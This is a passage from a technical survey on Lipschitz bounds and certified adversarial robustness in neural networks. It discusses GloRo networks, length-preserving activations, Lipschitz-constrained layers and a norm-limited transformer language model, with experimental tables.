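over the training images x, where λ sets the weight given to the attack. Ordinary adversarial training breaks some of these conditions. It usually tries to increase the classification loss, and its attacks are large enough to switch ReLUs. The equivalence is then only approximate.

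Roth and colleagues tested how close it is with a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, a penalty on the Jacobian norm at the training images, and Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the spectral norms of the layers. Ordinary training reached 93.5% accuracy on unaltered images. They tuned the two penalties to roughly match the accuracy of adversarial training, and these three methods reached between 81.5% and 84.6%.

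Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty made the network equally robust, and both greatly reduced the Jacobian's singular values at test images. The penalty on layer norms had almost no effect on those singular values and did not make the network much more robust. It lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, so it was not too weak to matter. Running ten rounds of power iteration per training step instead of one made no difference.

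The Jacobian penalty and adversarial training also changed the network mainly around the data. They reduced the number of ReLUs that noise switched on or off near test images, but not near random inputs. The network could therefore become much flatter around photographs without becoming flatter elsewhere.

Roth and colleagues say that their theorem confirms the long-standing argument that a network's vulnerability depends on its spectral properties. The theorem confirms this for the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the data. The result for the layer-norm penalty is evidence against the argument for the spectral norms of individual layers, but their network also used batch normalization, which may have weakened the penalty.

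### Why the experiments disagree

These findings are compatible if robustness depends on the slope near the data relative to the margin. Layer norms would then matter only to the extent that they limit that slope. In Newhouse and colleagues' more robust network, the product of the layer norms was less than 1 in Euclidean terms, so the network could not be steep anywhere. In Liang and Huang's networks, the batch normalization layers could undo the effect of smaller weights, and the bound may have stayed too large to limit the slope in practice.

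Network size may explain why robust training affected the bounds differently. A digit classifier with 50 hidden units has little capacity to be flat near the data and steep elsewhere, so making it flatter near the data probably also lowers its global Lipschitz constant. Training could instead make a deep network flatter near the data by changing how its layers fit together, without reducing their norms.

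The experiments behind this explanation used different networks, norms and attacks, and none of them tests it directly. A direct test would train networks with the same architecture and optimizer, without normalization, and vary only the limit on the layer norms. It would report each network's margins and Jacobian norms at test images, and its accuracy under attack. If the ratio of Jacobian norm to margin predicted robustness, and adding the layer norms did not improve the prediction, the layer norms would matter only through their effect on the Jacobian norm.

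## When training makes the product bound nearly tight

The very loose bounds described so far come from networks trained without regard to the bound. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions, and many different sets of weights give the same predictions, so nothing in the objective favours weights whose norms have a small product. When the bound is part of the training objective, it can come within 10% or 20% of the steepest slope anyone has found. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and for a transformer language model the drop has so far been severe.

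### A loss that contains the bound

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, added an extra class to an ordinary classifier, meaning "cannot certify". They called the result a GloRo Net. Let y_j be the network's highest score, and let K_i be an upper bound on how fast the score of class i can change as the input moves. For attacks of length up to ε, the extra class gets the score

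y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε.

K_iε is the most that another class's score can rise, and K_jε is the most that the top score can fall. If y_j is larger than y_⊥, no attack of length ε can change the prediction. For example, suppose the top two scores are 5 and 2, ε is 0.4, and K is 3 for both classes. The extra class then scores 2 + 6 × 0.4 = 4.4, which is below 5, so the prediction is certified. If K were 4 for both classes, the extra class would score 5.2 and the prediction would not be certified.

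The extra class is never the correct label, so the usual classification loss treats every uncertified example as a mistake. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not help, because y_j and y_⊥ grow together. The network has to lower the bound relative to its margins, either by becoming flatter or by computing much the same function with weights whose norms have a smaller product.

Leino and colleagues computed the bound from the product of the layers' spectral norms. At each training step they ran only a few rounds of power iteration, starting from the previous step's vector. This can underestimate the norms, so they ran the iteration to convergence before certification. Because the bound is global, they needed to compute it only once, and certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set then took 0.4 seconds.

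They also proved that global Lipschitz constants can, in principle, certify any finite set of points that local ones can. If a classifier's local constants certify its predictions on those points, another classifier makes the same predictions and certifies them with its global constant. This second classifier uses the distance to the boundary between the classes as its score, which makes the function equally steep everywhere. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a function, or that the function's product bound will be tight.

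### How tight the trained bounds are

To test how tight the bound is, Leino and colleagues searched for pairs of inputs where the gap between two class scores changed most per unit of distance. They started from 100 random pairs of test images and took 7,500 gradient steps from each. The table compares the results for fully trained networks. MinMax is an activation function that sorts units in pairs, and Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

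| Data | Training | Upper bound | Steepest slope found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 54,000 | 140 | 390 |
| MNIST | GloRo with ReLU | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.07 |
| MNIST | GloRo with MinMax | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo with MinMax | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 2.2 × 10⁷ | 360 | 61,000 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo with ReLU | 7.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo with MinMax | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 |

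The MNIST networks have seven layers of weights and six rounds of activations. A ratio of 390 works out to an average factor of 2.7 per round, and a ratio of 1.2 to about 1.03. The bound can stay nearly tight in a deep network if each layer adds almost no slack.

As with the earlier searches, these ratios are upper limits on the looseness, so the true ratios for the ordinary networks could be well below 390 and 61,000. A better search could only bring the GloRo networks' ratios closer to 1. Leino and colleagues suggest that searching is harder with larger images, which may explain part of the trend from MNIST to Tiny-ImageNet. They also used fewer rounds of power iteration when training on the larger images, and more rounds might have produced tighter bounds.

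The bounds are looser for slopes near the data. For the networks with MinMax, the steepest slope found close to a test image averaged 35% of the global bound on MNIST and 6% on Tiny-ImageNet.

The GloRo networks were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary networks, but many of their predictions could be certified, while none of the ordinary networks' could. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.7% to 77.0%, but the GloRo network classified 58.4% of the test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.141. If the steepest slope found were a valid bound, that share would rise to about 64%, so the remaining looseness in the bound lowers it by at most about six percentage points.

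### Why a penalty can remove the slack

Kuang and colleagues attribute this tightening to surplus freedom in the weights. This is the point of their theorem about networks with no activations whose layers multiply to the identity, where the product bound K is exact only if every weight matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. The proof starts from the last matrix, W_L. The layers below it must multiply to its inverse, which gives

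K ≥ ‖W_L‖ ‖W_L⁻¹‖.

The right-hand side is the condition number of W_L, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. A condition number is never below 1, so K can equal 1 only if W_L has condition number 1. The same argument applies to the other layers, so K = 1 requires every weight matrix to have condition number 1 and therefore to be a multiple of an orthogonal matrix.

A penalty on the bound could turn the earlier pair diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) into two identity matrices without reducing accuracy, lowering the bound from 100 to 1. The ordinary training loss is the same for both pairs, so minimizing it does not require lowering the bound.

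ReLU networks have less of this freedom. Between two linear layers, one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse without changing the function. With ReLUs between the layers, the simplest changes that preserve the function are reordering the units and rescaling them by positive factors. A penalty can still correct badly scaled units and shrink the weights of dead units, which get no gradient from the classification loss. But the theorem does not guarantee that a ReLU network can reach a tight bound, and for some functions it cannot.

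### Functions that ReLU networks represent only loosely

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, found such a function in |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Huster and colleagues measured a change by its largest coordinate, so the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The first layer's weights, 1 and −1, are in separate rows, so its norm is 1. The second layer's weights, 1 and 1, are in the same row, so its norm is 2. The product is 2, and they proved that no ReLU network of any depth can compute the same function with a smaller product.

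The proof uses a quantity called the intrinsic variability, which is measured along a straight line of inputs. It is the sum of the sizes of all the changes in the network's slope, plus the size of the slope at each end. The slope of |x| changes by 2 at zero and has size 1 at both ends, so its total is 4. A straight line of slope 1 has a total of 2. Applying a ReLU never increases the total, and a weighted sum of functions has at most the weighted sum of their totals. A network whose layer norms multiply to k therefore has a total of at most 2k, so a network that computes |x| needs a k of at least 2.

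More turning points make the product bound looser. A zigzag with n turning points and slopes of 1 and −1 has an intrinsic variability of 2n + 2, so the product must be at least n + 1. With nine turning points, the product is at least 10, although the Lipschitz constant is still 1.

Huster and colleagues say that the limit carries over to spectral norms, but they rely on an inequality between the two norms that does not hold for every matrix. For a network with one hidden layer that computes |x|, the same minimum of 2 can be proved directly. The slope must be 1 far to the right, where only units with positive incoming weights are on, and −1 far to the left, where only units with negative incoming weights are on. So if each unit's incoming weight is multiplied by its outgoing weight, the absolute values of these products must add up to at least 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product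 of the two layers' spectral norms is at least that sum.

Huster and colleagues enlarged the certified radii of a digit classifier with 500 hidden units by penalizing the product bound. Increasing the penalty past a certain point reduced accuracy without improving the certificates, and adding layers helped only a little. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, which suggests that the networks could not fit the data well enough under the penalty. Huster's group also calculated that 95% of MNIST images are at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another digit, so a better classifier could in principle certify all of those images to a radius of 2.03.

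### Activations that preserve length

Huster and colleagues called for a family of networks that could represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound. In 2019, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed activations that sort their inputs. According to Leino and colleagues, networks with these activations can approximate any function with a given Lipschitz bound over a given domain.

MinMax, also called MaxMin, is the simplest of them. It groups the units into pairs and puts the smaller value of each pair first. A two-layer network can use it to compute |x|. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, MinMax sorts this into (−|x|, |x|)/√2, and the second layer subtracts the first entry from the second and divides by √2. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is exactly the Lipschitz constant of |x|.

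Sorting loses nothing because it only moves entries around. At almost every input, the Jacobian of MinMax is a permutation matrix P, which leaves the length of every vector unchanged. The Jacobian of the whole network is

J = W_K P_{K−1} W_{K−1} ⋯ P₁ W₁.

Suppose that no layer is wider than the one before it, and that the rows of every weight matrix are perpendicular and have length 1. Each weight matrix then satisfies WWᵀ = I, and each P satisfies PPᵀ = I. In the product JJᵀ, the factors cancel in pairs from the middle outward, which leaves JJᵀ = I. The Jacobian's spectral norm therefore equals the product bound, 1, at almost every input. A gradient passed back through the network also keeps its length.

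A ReLU instead sets entries to zero. As with He initialization, the layers then need larger norms to restore the slope, and those larger norms raise the bound for every activation pattern.

Even sorting networks can have loose bounds if a layer widens. Suppose one layer copies x into the first of two units and the next layer uses only the second. Where the activation does not swap the two units, the slope is 0, although both layers have spectral norm 1. Requiring exact preservation, JJᵀ = I, would also rule out many functions, because the network could not be flat anywhere. That restriction suits a score that measures distance to a class boundary.

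In the GloRo experiments, MinMax mainly improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 67.9% with ReLU to 77.0% with MinMax, and the certified share rose from 51.0% to 58.4%. The bounds were about equally tight with either activation, and on MNIST the ReLU network had the tighter bound. Training against the bound can therefore make it tight for ReLU networks too, but it restricts them to functions they can represent with a small bound.

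### Training against a different bound

A network's product bound can be loose even when its Lipschitz constant is accurately known. Wang and Manchester showed this by training several kinds of network, with a limit on their Lipschitz constants, to fit a square wave that jumps between 0 and 1. No continuous function can match the jumps, so a good fit uses all the slope the limit allows. With the limit set at 1, a network built from their Sandwich layers reached 99.9% of it, but the product of its layers' spectral norms was 65.9.

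Sandwich layers enforce the bound from LipSDP, a semidefinite method that considers neighbouring layers together. This bound was almost exact here, but training did nothing to keep the product of the spectral norms small, so the product overstated the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 66.

The norms of orthogonal layers multiply to the limit, but together the layers reached only 74.1% of it. Each layer was at least 99.1% tight on its own, so nearly all the gap came from combining them. On CIFAR-100, networks with 48 million parameters classified 57.5% of unaltered images correctly with Sandwich layers and 52.2% with orthogonal layers. Under an attack of length 0.141, their accuracies were 48.5% and 42.5%. The greater freedom of the Sandwich layers seems to have been useful in practice.

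### Lower loss under the product bound

Kuang and colleagues later got better results with the product bound by changing the activation. Their quadrature activation replaces each value x with the pair (cos x, sin x). As x changes, the pair moves around a circle at the same speed, so every small change keeps its length. If the next layer computes A cos x + B sin x, the output is a wave whose height and steepest slope are both √(A² + B²). This is also the spectral norm of the row (A, B), so the product bound is exact for this small network.

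With sines and cosines, the network no longer needs biases to shift its hidden units, because changing A and B shifts the wave. The effect of a shift now appears in the weights, which removes one source of looseness that Kuang and colleagues identified.

To keep the product bound K below a limit L\*, they trained the network on

(classification loss) + μK

and multiplied μ by K/L\* every 200 steps. The penalty grows while the bound is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. They compared quadrature and ReLU networks trained this way with four designs that satisfy the limit automatically:

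- **Sandwich** layers, described above.
- **AOL** (almost-orthogonal layers), which rescale the columns of each weight matrix until its norm is at most 1.
- **CPL** (convex potential layers), which replace h with h − (2/‖W‖²) W ReLU(Wᵀh + b).
- **SLL** (SDP-based Lipschitz layers), which generalize CPL by giving the units separate trainable scales.

The table shows the average training loss on MNIST near the end of training, in millionths, for five of the ten limits they tried.

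| Limit L\* | Sandwich | AOL | CPL | SLL | ReLU with penalty | Quadrature with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 440 | 16,600 | **305** | 395 | 3,300 | 548 |
| 16.7 | 41.7 | 4,600 | **31.6** | 48.0 | 322 | 36.6 |
| 21.5 | 9.85 | 2,100 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 83.9 | **8.97** |
| 46.4 | 0.802 | 82.8 | 3.60 | 6.74 | 0.928 | **0.207** |
| 100 | 0.0209 | 5.51 | 0.293 | 2.35 | 0.0152 | **0.0084** |

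The quadrature network had the lowest loss at the seven limits from 21.5 upward, and CPL had the lowest at the three tighter limits. At a limit of 10, Sandwich and SLL also beat the quadrature network. CPL may have done better at the tighter limits because its layers preserve length well. With a single unit of weight 1 and no bias, a CPL layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which is −|x|, so it can represent the absolute value at its true Lipschitz constant even though it uses a ReLU.

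Penalizing the product bound worked badly for the ordinary ReLU network when the limit was tight but well when it was generous, which fits Huster and colleagues' argument. At a limit of 10, the network's loss was 7.5 times Sandwich's, but at 100 it was slightly lower than Sandwich's.

These differences had little effect on digit classification, where every method at every limit had a test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79%. Kuang and colleagues did not search for the trained networks' steepest slopes, so the losses show that the product bound can be a good training constraint but not how loose it is.

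In their other, harder experiment, autoencoders had to compress digit images into a few numbers and reconstruct them, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a norm that the network learned. The quadrature network's reconstruction error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best method that uses only a linear map and a shift. The MaxMin network's error was almost the same as that of principal component analysis. An activation that preserves length makes a tight bound possible, but it does not ensure that training finds a useful nonlinear function.

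### A transformer with an enforced bound

Language models are harder to bound because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and neither does layer normalization without a safeguard against dividing by zero. Newhouse and colleagues removed the normalization, changed the attention and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They trained their largest model, which has 145 million parameters, on internet text and compared it with a carefully tuned baseline from a contest to train a small language model quickly.

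The model has 24 blocks, half of them attention and half ordinary two-layer networks called MLPs. In an ordinary transformer, each block adds its output to its input x. Newhouse and colleagues used a weighted average instead:

(23/24)x + (1/24)block(x).

If L bounds the Lipschitz constant before a block and B bounds the block's own constant, the bound afterwards is

L × (23/24 + B/24).

When B is at most 1, the bound does not grow with depth. For an MLP block, B comes from multiplying the norms of its two weight matrices. These norms are again based on root-mean-square sizes, taking the largest value across tokens (pieces of text).

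Attention needs an extra step. For each token it computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to decide how much of each value to pass on. Its slope depends on how large these vectors are. Newhouse and colleagues bound the slope of this operation by

max(1, ‖v‖ × max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values. The algorithm therefore first works through the network to bound the size of every activation, and then uses those sizes to bound the slopes.

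The table below gives the main results. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly, and the first column is the limit on each weight matrix's norm.

| Norm limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Validation accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 (smooth cap on singular values) | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
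| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (contest baseline) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

With a norm limit of 1, the blocks add almost nothing to the bound, most of which comes from multiplying the final scores by 8. But this model predicted only about half as many tokens correctly as the baseline. Matching the baseline required a norm limit of 16 and four times as much training text, and the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. Keeping the bound small reduced accuracy less on the easier task of predicting characters of Shakespeare, where a transformer with three attention blocks and three MLP blocks reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

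Most of the 264 orders of magnitude come from attention. If both norms in an MLP block are 16, B is 256, and the block multiplies the bound by about 11.6. Twelve such blocks contribute about 13 orders of magnitude. The attention blocks contribute far more because their slopes depend on the product of two activation sizes, and the bounds on those sizes also grow from block to block. Doubling the depth can therefore much more than double the logarithm of the bound.

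The measured activations suggest that the model never approaches this worst case. The MLP blocks alone allow activations to grow by a factor of about 10¹², yet the largest activation entry that Newhouse and colleagues found in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. Since the bound assumes enormous queries, keys and values, it probably overstates the slopes on ordinary text by a very large factor.

But a function can have a steep slope even if its activations are small. For example, sin(1000x) never exceeds 1, yet its slope reaches 1,000. Small activations alone also wouldn't make the formula's bound small. If the queries, keys and values never had a size above 160 on any text, and all the weight norms were 16, the same calculation would still give roughly 10⁸⁰. The study reports no lower estimate of the true constant.

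The contrast with the baseline's 148,480 also has more than one cause. The baseline's activation function squares its positive inputs, so an input of 385 produces that number. Newhouse and colleagues replaced this function with a scaled GELU. Another baseline, with modified attention and averaging but no weight limits, had a maximum activation of 1,464.

The weight limits did help keep training stable. The same model, which had no normalization, diverged without them. Luo and colleagues describe a similar argument for LipsFormer, a 2023 transformer design that replaces dot-product attention and layer normalization with Lipschitz alternatives. The argument is that Lipschitz continuity matters more for stable training than standard measures such as layer normalization.

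But LipsFormer does not limit its weights during training. When Newhouse and colleagues trained a version of it on the same internet text, its final bound was about 10¹³⁰ and its accuracy was 30.1%. The official code also omits a small constant from the attention formula, which may make any finite bound impossible. In their October 2026 survey, Brau and colleagues still consider it an open question whether transformers need the Lipschitz property to train well. The contest baseline reached 39.4% accuracy without that property, so normalization was enough at this scale.
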